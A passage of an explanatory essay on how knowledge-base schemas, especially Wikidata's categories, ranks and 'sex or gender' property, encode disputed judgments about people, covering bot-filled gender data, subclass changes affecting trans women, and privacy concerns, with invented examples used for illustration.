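# How the categories of knowledge bases encode disputed judgments about people and states

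## How a knowledge base states facts, and where judgment enters

A knowledge base, or knowledge graph, is a store of facts about things and the relations between them, written so that machines can query it. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation created in 2012 and volunteers edit, is one of the largest public ones. Google has a private one, the Knowledge Graph, which supplies the boxes of facts in its search results, and hospitals, insurers and libraries run similar but more specialised systems. Before a system can store facts, someone has to decide which categories exist, what people may record about a thing, and which values each field accepts. These decisions make up the schema, which computer scientists also call an ontology. Most are uncontroversial, but a few concern matters on which people disagree, such as whether a person has one nationality or several, or which country a city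 belongs to. In those cases, the design of a field can favour one side before anyone enters any data.

### Statements, qualifiers and ranks

The basic unit is the statement, which has a subject, a property and a value. Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, in *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, use the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. Messi is the subject, "country of citizenship" is the property, and Wikidata has one statement with the value Argentina and another with Spain. Editors can add qualifiers to a statement, such as its dates or the name of whoever disputes it, and references to its sources. The statement for Argentina has a start date in 1987, the year Messi was born, and the one for Spain has a start date in 2005.

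Under Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, every statement also has a rank, which is normal by default. Editors mark a statement as preferred if it is the most current or best represents consensus, and as deprecated if they know it to be wrong, like the old doctrine that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. Deprecated statements stay in the database, partly so that nobody adds them again.

Ranks determine what most users get. Wikidata's query service has the data in two forms. The full form contains all statements with their ranks, qualifiers and references. The short form contains only the statements of the best available rank, which are the preferred ones if there are any and the normal ones otherwise. These are called truthy statements. The Wikimedia developers' task page *Allow searching in GraphQL by best rank* describes them as the value alone, without qualifiers and references. Ferranti and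 colleagues illustrate the effect with the capital of the United States. New York City (1785 to 1790) has normal rank and Washington, D.C. (from 1800) has preferred rank, so the simple query for the capital returns only Washington. A user who wants both has to write a longer query over the full statements.

When Wikidata editors use the preferred rank to mark the most current value, the "truthy" statements give nearly everyone the answer they want. But editors also use that rank for the value closest to consensus, and the truthy statements don't show which they meant. A value missing from them may be out of date, or it may be a well-sourced minority view. Wikidata lets editors enter contradicting values as long as each has a source, and asks them to settle disputes by discussion and give the preferred rank to the consensus value, if there is one. Editors can also name who disputes a value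 with the qualifier "statement disputed by". A user who queries only the truthy statements sees none of this.

### Classes and constraints

A class is a category, and a subclass is a narrower category whose members all belong to the wider one. Assigning a person, place or organisation to a class is called entity typing. Wikidata's editors do this with the property "instance of", and they link a subclass to its wider class with "subclass of". Software follows those links, so an editor who types a tower as a skyscraper also types it, in effect, as a building. The skyscraper and building pair comes from Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Subject class*.

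One bad link can therefore have large effects. Researchers at the University of Milan, who rank Wikidata's items by importance, found that their top-ranked theorem was "Conspiracy theory". As they explain in Wikirank's *FAQ*, Wikidata listed conspiracy theory as an instance of reductionism, and a chain of subclasses ran from reductionism through simplism, modeling assumption and lemma to theorem. That is an undisputed mistake, but other typing decisions are deliberate. Editors type every person as "human" and never as "man" or "woman", according to Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/None of*, and record gender in a separate property.

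Wikidata's editors write property constraints, which are rules about what values a property should take, how many it should have, and which kinds of thing it should describe. Wikidata uses these instead of a fixed formal ontology that would reject whatever does not fit. Ferranti and colleagues count 32 types of constraint and estimate that 99% of properties have at least one. The "capital" property, for example, should have a single value unless the values differ in start date or another listed qualifier. The Canary Islands, which have two co-capitals, are a named exception.

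These constraints flag unusual values but do not block them. According to the developers' task page *Inform users about constraint violation*, the software saves the value and shows the editor a warning. There are three levels of severity (mandatory, normal and suggestion), and even a mandatory constraint is enforced only by pressure from other editors. Constraints still influence what editors enter. If a property has a list of allowed values, the editing form suggests those values, as Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/One of* notes for the side of the road on which a country drives. This is harmless for roads, but for a question about a person, the suggested answers are likely to become the usual ones.

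Ontologies written in formal logic are stricter. In *Bias in ontologies* (2021), the computer scientist Maria Keet describes one called Genet, designed to let a robot act on its owner's moral outlook. Genet recognises four kinds of entity with moral value: humans, nature, non-human animals and other sentient beings. Suppose a user wants to add robots to these and states, reasonably, that a robot is not a human, an animal or part of nature. The reasoning software then deduces that robots are sentient. If the user denies this too, the software concludes that the class of robots can have no members. To represent a robot that matters morally without being sentient, the user must rewrite the original axioms and give up compatibility with Genet.

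### Five kinds of schema choice

The decisions that can take a side in a dispute fall into five kinds.

- Which properties exist: without a field for a fact, nobody can record it. Keet imagines an employer who insures employees' spouses and has to decide whether the system should hold the spouse's gender at all.
- Which values are allowed: CODO, an ontology for the records of COVID-19 patients, defines gender as a list with exactly two members, Female and Male.
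- Which class sits under which: if obesity is a subclass of disease, the link carries through to health records and from there to insurers' databases. Keet notes that an expert panel of the Obesity Society openly gave funding for treatment and research as the main reason for the classification.
- How many values a thing may have: the same employer must decide whether the system will accept more than one spouse. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* treats place of birth as a property that generally has one value, which few people would contest. Nationality is another matter.
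- What a blank means: in Wikidata's *Data model*, "no value" means that none exists, as opposed to "unknown value", which covers four situations. The value may be lost to history, or nobody may ever have known it. The editor may know that there is one without knowing what it is, or may know it but find no Wikidata item for it. A field can also simply be absent, and then nothing follows about the world. Software that reads an absent spouse as "unmarried" has turned silence into a fact.

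These are all limits of the schema, whereas a coverage gap is a missing fact that the schema would have allowed someone to record. If Wikidata has no date of birth for a judge, an editor can add it because the property exists. If a database accepts only one nationality per person, nobody can record a second. A user who sends a query cannot tell the difference, since the answer is missing either way, but adding data fixes only a coverage gap. Keet observes that one usually cannot tell from the ontology alone whether its makers left out a class on purpose, thought it unnecessary or ran out of time. Whatever the reason, the omission limits what people can enter.

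### One person under two schemas

Sam Oriel is an invented sculptor, and Norland and Estmark are invented countries. A 1950 entry in Norland's civil register lists Oriel as male. Oriel has been a citizen of Norland since birth and also of Estmark since 1981. In a 1992 memoir, Oriel wrote of having been non-binary since childhood.

Schema A requires one gender, from a list of two, and one nationality. Schema B accepts any number of genders and citizenships, each with dates and a source.

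| | Schema A | Schema B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | male | male (from 1950, civil register); non-binary (from 1992, memoir) |
| Nationality | Estmark | Norland (from 1950, birth record); Estmark (from 1981, naturalisation record) |

The editor using Schema A chose Estmark as Oriel's citizenship because Oriel's career took place there, and chose "male" because no option on the list was closer to the memoir. The entry cannot record the other citizenship, the dates or the source of "male", and it does not show readers that the editor had to choose.

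Schema B also has limits, which are easier to miss. Its nationality field covers legal citizenship, so an editor cannot record which country Oriel feels part of. A start date of 1992 for "non-binary" suggests a change that year, but the memoir describes something lifelong. If the editor moves the date back to 1950, the two gender values contradict each other from the start, and the editor has no way to record that the register may have been wrong all along.

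A query for Oriel's gender and nationality returns one row under Schema A: male, Estmark. Under Schema B, the same query returns four rows, because a standard query pairs each gender with each citizenship, and a program that counts each row as a person will count four sculptors. If the editors of Schema B use Wikidata's ranks to mark "non-binary" and "Estmark" as preferred, a query over the truthy statements returns a single row with those two values and no dates or sources. That row has the same format as Schema A's but gives a different gender.

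If nobody had entered the Norland citizenship under Schema B, the query would return only Estmark, as it does under Schema A, but the cause would be a coverage gap. An editor with the birth record could quickly add Norland under Schema B, but would have to delete Estmark first under Schema A.

### Bias in data, schemas and inferences

In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018) distinguish bias in the data, bias in the schema, and bias that arises when software draws inferences. To examine data bias, they plotted more than a million located entities from the English edition of DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, against population density. The entities cluster where people live in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but not across large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. The pattern largely persists in other language editions and other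 sources. These are gaps in coverage rather than in the schema, because DBpedia's class for theatres can be applied to a theatre anywhere.

Janowicz and colleagues base their case for schema bias on how people build ontologies. A group of engineers and subject experts usually works from the top down with some application in mind, and the categories reflect the group's outlook. Vocabularies for points of interest can have hundreds of classes for kinds of restaurants, bars and music venues but only a handful for natural features such as rivers. To measure this, they analysed the 168 classes for places in the 2015 DBpedia ontology. The classes had 0.994 links each on average, and more than 75% scored near zero on PageRank, a measure of importance based on incoming links.

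Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Any hierarchy of 168 classes in which every class except the top one has one parent contains 167 links, or 0.994 per class. Classes at the bottom have no classes beneath them to link upwards, so low scores for most of them are unsurprising. The analysis shows that the hierarchy is shallow, but not whose outlook it reflects.

Their comparison of theatres is better evidence. DBpedia, the place-name database GeoNames and the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names all have a class called "Theater". GeoNames aims to include every theatre now in existence, DBpedia includes those of cultural or historical note, and the Getty thesaurus includes those that matter for works of art. Statistics computed on the three classes differ greatly. A theatre missing from the Getty thesaurus may look like a gap in coverage when it actually falls outside what the compilers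 meant by the word.

In its work on inference, the group extracted all popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia, added the missing fact that all of them were male, and ran a program that learns rules from data. The program learned with very high confidence that popes, five-star generals and presidents are men. The rule holds for popes by definition of the office, and for generals because the rank is no longer in use and the list is closed. For presidents, it only fits everyone so far. Nothing in the data distinguishes these cases, so someone who knows what the categories mean has to decide which rule a machine may apply to future cases.

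### Where schema bias comes from

Keet identifies eight sources of bias in formal ontologies. She calls a bias explicit when the modellers chose knowingly between alternatives, and implicit when they introduced it without noticing. She classes philosophical, practical, scientific and economic biases as explicit, and the other four can be either. She then examined three ontologies that separate groups had built for COVID-19 in mid-2020. CIDO, which had 82 classes in the file she assessed, was for research data on the virus, drugs and vaccines. CODO, from India, had 51 classes and was for patient records. COVoc, from the European Bioinformatics Institute, had 541 and was for sorting scientific papers. The examples in the table are Keet's, and several come from outside these three ontologies.

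| Source of bias | Example | CIDO | CODO | COVoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | whether abstract entities exist | yes | no | yes |
| Purpose | a model built for fast data processing | no | yes | yes |
| Science | virus as a kind of organism | no | no | yes |
| Granularity | former soldiers grouped with civilians | uncertain | yes | yes |
| Language | French has two words for "river" | yes | no | no |
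| Socio-cultural | family or household as the unit | yes | yes | yes |
| Political or religious | "aggrieved group" or "terrorist organisation" | yes | yes | yes |
| Economic | obesity as a disease | no | no | no |

Her clearest finding is that CIDO's developers had made experimental drugs in clinical trials a subclass of COVID-19 drugs. A query for all COVID-19 drugs returns the members of every subclass, so when someone connects CIDO to a registry of trials, the results include hydroxychloroquine, which no country had approved for the disease. CIDO also had only two kinds of testing site, drive-through stations and organisations authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Staff at the walk-through centre at Dublin Airport would have had to choose whichever seemed less wrong, and they would not all have made the same choice.

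In CODO, a spouse is the only family member whose infection counts as exposure. Keet reads this as assuming a nuclear family and argues that "household" would suit more of the world, since grandparents, cousins or domestic workers may live in the home while a spouse works far away. Health workers who cannot record those contacts cannot trace the infection through them. COVoc listed male as the only biological sex, although papers on women and COVID-19 had been appearing since March 2020. Its ten countries included Hong Kong and Taiwan, whose status is disputed, and West Africa, which is a region.

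"Bias" in this assessment ranges from a contested view of the family to a mistake about West Africa. One person did the scoring, and some of the scores are uncertain. In a revised version later the same year, *An Exploration into Cognitive Bias in Ontologies*, Keet changed COVoc's economic entry from absent to uncertain, and left for future work the task of separating bias from modelling mistakes and lack of time. The study is good evidence that competent groups working on the same subject in the same months produced schemas with different gaps, but weaker evidence about how many of those differences were value judgments.

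### Can a category be right or wrong?

People have long disputed whether any schema could be free of such judgments, and the realist side has had great influence in biomedicine. The philosopher Barry Smith leads the development of Basic Formal Ontology, a set of top-level categories that more than 600 ontology projects use, according to IAI's *Barry Smith*. In *Beyond Concepts*, Smith (2004) argues against colleagues who define an ontology as a specification of somebody's concepts. He replies that, under this definition, nobody could tell a good ontology from a bad one, since each would be faithful to its makers' concepts. In his view, the general terms in a good ontology correspond to kinds of thing in reality, while a bad one has terms that correspond to nothing, as "phlogiston" did in chemistry. Smith takes the history of such errors as a reason to correct terms as science advances, not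 as evidence that the terms were only ever about ideas.

Smith and Ceusters take a more modest position in a later paper, *Ontological realism* (2010), presenting realism as a working method rather than a doctrine. Developers should assume that their terms refer to real types, but accept that any given term may not. "Electron" and "planet" name types, while "organism belonging to the King of Spain" names a mere collection. Deciding which terms name types is a matter for research. Smith and Ceusters count it as an advance that people grouped by their facial features were found to share the disorder trisomy 21. They describe the controversy over race in the same way, as a question of whether "race" denotes a type or only a collection. On this view, a knowledge base with a field for race may contain a factual error, just as a chemistry textbook can.

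Lord and Stevens (2010), in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, object that both camps already accept a world independent of our minds. The camps differ over whether the categories are also independent or come from social agreement, and the advice to respect the data gives no method for building an ontology. CIDO partly supports this objection. Its developers followed the principles of Basic Formal Ontology and still filed untested substances under drugs. A realist can fairly answer that this is an error only because there is a fact about which drugs work.

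Bowker and Star (1999) make the opposing case from the sociology of science. In *Sorting Things Out*, they hold that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think this is inescapable and not bad in itself, but that it makes classification an ethical choice, which brings advantage to some people and suffering to others. One of their examples is the US government's decision in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on official forms. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue because they wanted a form that described them accurately. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option, fearing that it would blur distinctions that policy depended on and weaken the statistics that helped protect them. The dispute was about how the form should classify people, not about whether some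 Americans have parents of different races.

The claim that every category favours someone does not by itself explain why conspiracy theory should not be classed as a kind of theorem. Smith's realism can explain this, but Smith limits his argument to the natural sciences and grants that ontologies for law, commerce and public administration deal with products of human convention. Citizenship, borders and heads of state are all such products. Even where the facts are plain, truth does not settle what to record. Sam Oriel does hold Estmark citizenship, so the editor who recorded only that fact recorded nothing false.

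### A test for value judgments

A choice is a value judgment when modellers who agree on the facts still choose differently because of their aims or values. The limit of one spouse and the 1997 decision on race are value judgments by this test. The chain from reductionism to theorem is not, since anyone who saw it would remove it. Neither is CIDO's treatment of hydroxychloroquine, provided the modellers agree that no regulator had approved it and that "drug" here means an approved treatment.

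The test separates judgments from errors but does not measure how much is at stake, so some minor cases also pass. Keet describes three ways to record that ventilation is a treatment for COVID-19: as a process in which a patient takes part, as a yes-or-no field on the patient's record, or as a cluster of search terms for finding papers. The three modellers have the same medical knowledge but different aims, since one wants reuse, another wants speed, and the third wants a wide search.

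One way to tell whether a dispute over a field is factual is to ask the parties what new fact would lead them to the same choice. If they can name one, such as the result of a clinical trial, their disagreement is factual and they should investigate it. The multiracial marchers and their opponents could not have named one, because each side already knew what the other knew about American families.

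## Sex and gender in Wikidata

Wikidata has a single property for a person's sex or gender, which editors call P21 after its number. Since 2013 they have argued over whether it should be one field or two, which values it should accept, and whether trans women belong under "female". Wikidata keeps every edit and discussion, so researchers can date the decisions. Metilli and Paolini (2023) give the fullest account in *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*. They start from the premise that gender is not binary and judge each decision by it.

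### One field for two concepts

An editor proposed a property for human gender on 2 February 2013. After a short discussion, editors created it two days later under the name "gender", with four allowed values: male, female, intersex and unknown. They did not include "genderqueer", although a user had created an item for it on 13 November 2012, the same day that editors imported "male" and "female" from Wikipedia. Editors later renamed the "genderqueer" item "non-binary".

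Each Wikidata property has a separate label in each language, and on the first day of the property for sex and gender, its labels did not agree. The Italian, Portuguese and Czech labels meant sex, while the English one changed from "gender" to "sex" and back, according to the Betty & Gordon Moore Library's *Wikidata and Gender* (2017). Editors working in different languages were therefore recording different things in the same field. To deal with the mismatch, in December 2013, after a long discussion, they merged the two concepts and relabelled the property in every language. The English label became "sex (or gender)" on 26 December and "sex or gender" on 28 January 2014.

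The merged label causes no trouble for most people, since the same word describes their sex and their gender. For a trans person, "female" may record either the sex on a birth certificate or how the person identifies, and nothing in the statement shows which. Metilli and Paolini acknowledge that they cannot tell which one the editor of any particular entry meant.

The Moore Library counted six allowed values in 2017 (male, female, genderqueer, intersex, transgender male and transgender female), and Metilli and Paolini counted 40 in December 2021. An editor who enters any other value only gets a warning, as with Wikidata's other constraints. The only value in use that was not on the 2021 list was "hermaphrodite", which was used for a snail.

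### How bots filled the field

Two days after the property appeared, a user asked for permission to run a bot, a program that edits automatically, to copy gender from Wikipedia's categories. The user gave the example of "Women physicists", a category whose members one could "safely assume" to be female. Editors approved the bot on 17 February 2013. Over the first two years, at least seven bots, each by a different developer, added a gender to the entries of millions of people. In June 2015, editors announced that the data were 93.8% complete.

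The bots used four kinds of evidence. The first two were Wikipedia's categories and the authority files that libraries keep to tell authors apart, which people had probably checked to some extent. The third was first names, so bots recorded anyone called Alice as a woman. This method fails for a name like Andrea, which usually belongs to men in Italy and to women in Germany. The fourth was the pronouns in a person's Wikipedia article, which a program counted to infer the person's gender from the most frequent one. Metilli and Paolini object that a person's pronouns need not match their gender, though they add that bots used this method on a smaller scale.

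Volunteers from projects such as WikiProject LGBT and Art+Feminism later corrected errors by hand. Metilli and Paolini think that many remain, but they do not estimate an error rate. About 7.5 million people had a value by April 2022, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 7,500 errors. That would hardly change the ratio of men to women, but it is more than ten times the number of people recorded as non-binary. The errors would also be unevenly distributed, because a program that chooses between "male" and "female" from a first name misclassifies every non-binary person.

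The bots also made it harder to see where Wikidata lacked information about gender. Anyone can notice an empty field, but a gender guessed from a first name looks the same as one the person has stated publicly, at least to a user who sees only truthy statements. One wrong guess could also become evidence for another. A bot had inferred gender from pronouns, and notes from a conference talk in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve understanding and description of Wikidata gender labels* mention that editors later used P21 to fill in a separate property for personal pronouns, sometimes wrongly.

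Metilli, Melis and colleagues (2024), in *Do you care about my gender?*, find no explicit intention to exclude anyone. They write that some of the most influential early users had a binary view of gender, and that adding data quickly took priority over everything else. Editors were more careful with sexual orientation, which requires a citation, while sex or gender (P21) does not. Yet Wikidata lists P21 among the properties that may violate privacy, as Lindsey, Kuriger Suiter and Hanselman (2022) point out in *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms*. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found a sexual orientation for 0.2% of people and a sex or gender for 80% in data from August 2026. The citation rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because far fewer public sources mention a person's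 sexual orientation than their sex or gender.

### When "female" stopped including trans women

At first, editors recorded some trans people with the values "transgender male" and "transgender female" and others as male or female. In August 2013 the American whistleblower Chelsea Manning announced that she was trans, and editors repeatedly reversed each other's changes to her name and gender. After similar disputes over other people, editors used the transgender values more consistently.

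This meant that a trans woman was now included among Wikidata's women only if a link elsewhere in the database made "transgender female" a subclass of "female". Editors removed that link and the matching one for trans men in 2014, then restored both in 2016.

A Wikidata query follows subclass links only if the user specifies that it should. A narrow query for "female" returns only people with exactly that value, and a wide query also returns people whose value is a subclass of it. Suppose Wikidata has entries for three invented novelists. Ana is not trans, and her value is "female". Bea is a trans woman whose value is "transgender female". Cleo is also a trans woman, but a Wikidata editor entered her value as "female". The narrow query returns Ana and Cleo, and the wide query also returns Bea if "transgender female" is a subclass of "female".

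| | Until 2014 | 2014 to 2016 | After the 2016 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class tree | female → transgender female | female; transgender female (no link) | female → transgender female |
| Narrow query for "female" | Ana, Cleo | Ana, Cleo | Ana, Cleo |
| Wide query for "female" | Ana, Bea, Cleo | Ana, Cleo | Ana, Bea, Cleo |
| Query for "transgender female" | Bea | Bea | Bea |

Bea disappeared from the wide query for two years although nobody had edited her entry. Her gender was in the database the whole time, so this was not a coverage gap. A user who knew about the change could have asked for both values, but nothing in the results showed that this was necessary. Metilli and Paolini write that a user who queried Wikidata for all women in those years would not have received any trans women. That is true only for wide queries and people in Bea's position. Narrow queries had never returned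 her, and Cleo was in the results throughout.

The missing link had little effect on statistics. In April 2022, Wikidata had 61 trans women for every 100,000 women, so leaving them out would have lowered the number of women by less than 0.1%. The missing link mattered more for lists, such as a list of women novelists, because it left out particular people.

Metilli and Paolini call the restored tree correct, which follows from their view that trans women are women. An editor who took "female" to mean sex assigned at birth would have drawn the 2014 tree, and after the merger of December 2013 the property's name allowed either reading. Editors who read it differently could agree on every fact of Bea's life and still disagree about the link, so the link was a value judgment. If the property had meant only one thing, they could at least have argued about whether the link followed from the definition.

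### How the values fit together now

The most detailed description of the class tree is the one that Metilli and Paolini made in December 2021. In simplified form, it looked like this:

- gender
  - non-binary (with subclasses such as agender, genderfluid, hijra and two-spirit)
  - genderqueer
  - third gender
  - transgender person (transfeminine, transmasculine)
- gendered
  - female (cisgender female, transgender female)
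  - male (cisgender male, transgender male)

Metilli and Paolini know of no model of gender like this in the literature, and they could not find out why "gender" and "gendered" are separate. The split seems to date from 2020, when editors replaced a tree based on sex, in which "female" was a subclass of "female organism", with one based on gender. If so, the editors changed what "female" meant for well over a million people without editing any of those people's entries.

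In this description of the tree, trans women are under "female" and trans men under "male", but neither group is under "transgender person". A wide query for transgender people would therefore miss Bea, although one for women would find her.

Wikidata's policy requires a source for every statement, but editors often leave subclass links without one. A source would help with the subclasses of "non-binary", which include hijra, a South Asian identity, kathoey, a Thai one, and two-spirit, which some Indigenous North Americans use. Metilli and Paolini consider this classification accurate only if everyone recorded under those terms accepts "non-binary" as an umbrella term, which they think would be very difficult to check. Lindsey and colleagues cite a related objection from Kalani Adolpho, who writes on library cataloguing, that classifying people of other cultures as transgender against their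 will is a colonial imposition.

Editors have since shortened the labels to "trans man" and "trans woman", and Kronk confirms that in August 2026 Wikidata still had them as separate values from "male" and "female". Finding all the women in Wikidata therefore requires a broad query or one that names both "female" and "trans woman". *Modelling Gender Diversity* (2022), a proposal for databases of historical sources, is partly meant to avoid this problem. It puts the details of how a person's gender was established into qualifiers, so that even a naive query gives a valid result.

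### Mothers, fathers and siblings

Wikidata also expresses gender through family relations. It originally had separate properties for brother and sister, uncle and aunt, and mother and father, so an editor had to choose one of the pair to record a non-binary person as somebody's relative. In 2013 editors replaced "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative". Editors can still specify an aunt with the qualifier "kinship to subject".

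"Sibling" replaced "brother" and "sister" in 2017, and "stepparent" replaced "stepfather" and "stepmother". The sibling change required long discussions, and much of the opposition concerned language. Several languages have no everyday word for a sibling, and the Italian label has to read "fratello o sorella" (brother or sister). The change lost little information, because siblings who have their own entries usually have their gender recorded there.

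Wikidata editors proposed replacing the properties "mother" and "father" with "parent" in 2013, 2015 and 2016, but never reached the wide consensus that such a change needs. Both properties still existed on 30 March 2022. In *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, Baker and Mahal (2024) include them among the Wikidata properties they reused for their own knowledge base on women's work in archaeology, history and heritage.

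Editors added a property called "parent (unspecified)" without replacing "mother" and "father". It lets people record a non-binary parent, which the older schema did not allow. But "unspecified" can mean either that the editor doesn't know whether the parent was the mother or the father, or that the editor knows the parent is neither. A program that builds family trees from "mother" and "father" alone will also leave out a parent recorded this way, for the same reason that a narrow query leaves out Bea.

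### The counts of 2022

In April 2022, Metilli and Paolini counted everyone in Wikidata with a value for P21 and compared the smaller groups with published population estimates. They found about 5.7 million men and 1.8 million women, including 282 trans men and 1,089 trans women.

| Group | People in Wikidata | Per 100,000 in Wikidata | Per 100,000 in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans women and men | 1,371 | 18 | at least 355 |
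| Non-binary people | 585 | 8 | about 360 |
| Intersex people | 132 | 2 | at least 18 |

Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys (2022), in *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing*, describe men as outnumbering women almost fivefold, although their totals give a ratio of just over three to one. A dashboard they consulted showed 82% male and 18% female a few weeks later, presumably because it counted a different set of entries.

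Metilli and Paolini conclude that Wikidata severely under-represents all three smaller groups. This is plausible, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The estimate for non-binary people comes from a study of adults in the United States today, while Wikidata covers people of every country and century. Metilli and Paolini acknowledge that an editor can rarely justify calling a historical person non-binary. Only 13 of the 585 non-binary people were born in the nineteenth century, against 484 in the twentieth. The figures also depend on where people speak openly about being non-binary and which editors take an interest, since 156 of the 585 were born in the United States and 56 in the whole European Union.

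The schema cannot be the main cause, since by 2022 it had allowed these values for years. The remaining causes are gaps in coverage, errors by bots and the limits of historical evidence, and the totals don't show how much each contributes. Metilli and Paolini see possible evidence of the bot errors in people's occupations. Researcher is one of the most common occupations for men and women in Wikidata, because editors imported large sets of publication data, but few of the non-binary people are researchers. Some of the imported researchers may have the wrong gender recorded.

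They also studied how editors talked about gender. A program collected 232,688 discussions from 2,511 pages and kept those with at least one of 79 keywords. Four people read the 1,829 left after further filtering and judged 604 relevant. Software then identified nine topics by looking for words that tend to occur together. These included personal names, family relations, bots and the sourcing of gender data. "Non-binary" was not among the ten leading words in any topic, and it ranked 24th in the topic on gender identities.

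Metilli and Paolini take this as a sign that editors have neglected non-binary people. It does show how rarely the word came up in English, but the study had excluded 2,065 discussions because they were in other languages, more than three times as many as it kept. Some of the hardest disputes, like the one over siblings, were about which words exist in which language. According to *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025), Weathington and Brubaker's 2023 study of Wikidata's properties for queer identities highlighted social and technical frictions between editors with different backgrounds, views and understandings of queer terms.

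### What libraries and archives do

Many people now add biographical data to Wikidata as part of their jobs at libraries, archives or museums. In a study published in the journal *KULA*, Lindsey and colleagues surveyed such institutions in May 2021 through mailing lists and social media. They received 73 complete responses, 56 of them from the United States. When asked what they recorded about living people, 22 respondents chose sex or gender, 15 ethnic group, 12 race and 4 sexual orientation, while 19 recorded none of these. Of the 51 who answered a question about policies, 12 had no policy on such information and 19 had only an unwritten one.

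The survey reached people who were already interested in the subject, so its results are a poor guide to institutions in general. It also gives only weak support for one of its more worrying findings, that less than a quarter of respondents obtain this information from the person concerned. Lindsey and colleagues base this on 22 out of 114 responses, but 114 is the number of boxes ticked, and each respondent could tick several. Only 42 people answered the related question about references, so the share who ask the person may be closer to half.

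Of the 22 respondents who recorded sex or gender, 20 gave a reference, although Wikidata does not require one. Most of the 29 who described a goal for the data wanted to make material easier to find, such as works by women on a given subject, and others wanted to draw attention to inequities. But only 9 of 40 respondents had ever queried the data.

One respondent's institution had an informal policy of entering only male, female or non-binary, because specifying "transgender man" seemed "like a hot mess". This policy puts trans women in Cleo's position rather than Bea's. They appear in every query for women, but nobody can use the data to count trans people or find their work.

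### Complete data or sourced data

Early editors disagreed about whether Wikidata should grow as fast as possible or include only sourced statements. The case for completeness is that a full gender field lets people measure gaps in coverage. Wikipedia's shortage of biographies of women was well known but difficult to measure until Klein, Gupta and colleagues (2016) used Wikidata to do it in *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*. Women's share of the biographies in English Wikipedia rose from 15.5% in 2014 to 19.2% in 2022, and Odell and colleagues attribute much of the increase to volunteer projects such as Women in Red. Volunteers can tell whether such work succeeds only if most entries have a gender, and a small share of wrong guesses has little effect on women's measured share.

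A wrong guess about someone's gender can do that person a lot of harm, which is the best reason to require sources. A reference lets the next editor check the statement and correct it, whereas without one the two editors can only repeat their opinions. The rule also treats everyone alike, because it requires evidence even when a person's gender seems obvious. One early editor thought that requiring a reference for someone's sex would look "funny". The rule's weakness is that a source may itself rest on a guess. Authority files were the most common source in the *KULA* survey, and bots used the same kind of file in 2013. Even a fact with a good source may not be safe to publish.

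### A separate field for sex

In 2019 editors discussed a proposal to split P21 by renaming it "gender" and creating a new property for sex. Supporters argued that sex and gender are separate concepts that need separate fields, as some medical and statistical systems already have. The argument is strongest for people of the past. If the only evidence about someone is a baptismal register that lists them as female, an editor who enters "female" as their gender identity goes beyond the source. Baker and Mahal, who work with historical records, likewise criticise Wikidata for collapsing sex and gender and for ignoring how gender varies by period and place.

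Some opponents feared that people would use the new field to harass trans and non-binary people. If a trans woman's entry had an empty field labelled "sex", somebody might fill it with the sex on her birth certificate. Others pointed out that some languages do not distinguish the two concepts. Because of the 2013 merger, millions of existing values also do not show whether the editor meant sex or gender. Nobody could sort them into two fields without checking the sources, and the values guessed from first names have no source.

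Odell and colleagues found no consensus in 2022 on how to use Wikidata's "sex or gender" property, and Melis and Metilli still found none in 2024 (*How have you modelled my gender?*). Kronk's data from August 2026 contain it as a single property, so Wikidata had not split it into separate properties for sex and gender.

### Self-declared gender

Another approach is to record only what people have said about their own gender. Nobody else is in a better position to know, and the rule would have quickly settled the dispute over Chelsea Manning's entry. It also lets people's gender remain visible. Drawing on the work of WikiProject LGBT, Odell and colleagues argue that omitting gender, though it may seem a safe way to avoid mistakes, leaves less of a record of people who spent their lives fighting to be known by their gender.

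They describe a way to do this for university researchers. The editor looks at the person's own profile page, quotes the passage with the pronouns, archives the page and adds the dates. The reference also records that the editor inferred the gender from the grammar of the text or from a first name. Metilli and Paolini reject the same inference when a bot makes it. Here, however, the pronouns come from the person's own page, and a reader can see how the editor reached the value. Anyone who queries truthy statements can't see this, because those statements come without references.

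If Wikidata strictly required a public declaration before recording a person's gender, the field would be empty in most entries. Few people have declared a gender in public, because nobody asked them, and the dead can no longer do so. Those who have are disproportionately trans or non-binary, so a database of only declared genders would be of little use for measuring the shortage of women.

### No record for living people

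Lindsey and colleagues consider it the safest and arguably the most ethical practice to record no gender for living people. They warn that someone hostile to trans people could ask Wikidata for every trans person who works at a given university and have a list in seconds. The same facts may be scattered over profile pages and interviews, but a stalker would have to find those one at a time. In at least 47 countries people cannot legally change their gender, and some countries punish gay and trans people with prison or death. A woman who has never said publicly that she is trans could find private medical information about herself in a database that anyone can download. Once other databases have copied a statement, the person it describes can hardly withdraw it.

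Lindsey and colleagues do not document any case of someone using Wikidata this way, and they call for research to quantify the harm. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, since a victim would rarely learn where an attacker got a name.

Leaving the gender field empty protects trans people only if editors do it for everyone. If they did it for trans people alone, the empty field would itself identify them, because nearly everyone else would have a value. But a rule that covered everyone would also delete the gender of every living woman, and projects like Women in Red could no longer use Wikidata to check whether living women scientists were getting their share of new biographies. For institutions that record gender, Lindsey and colleagues recommend asking the person, and leaving the field empty if that is not possible.

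## Ethnic group and citizenship in Wikidata

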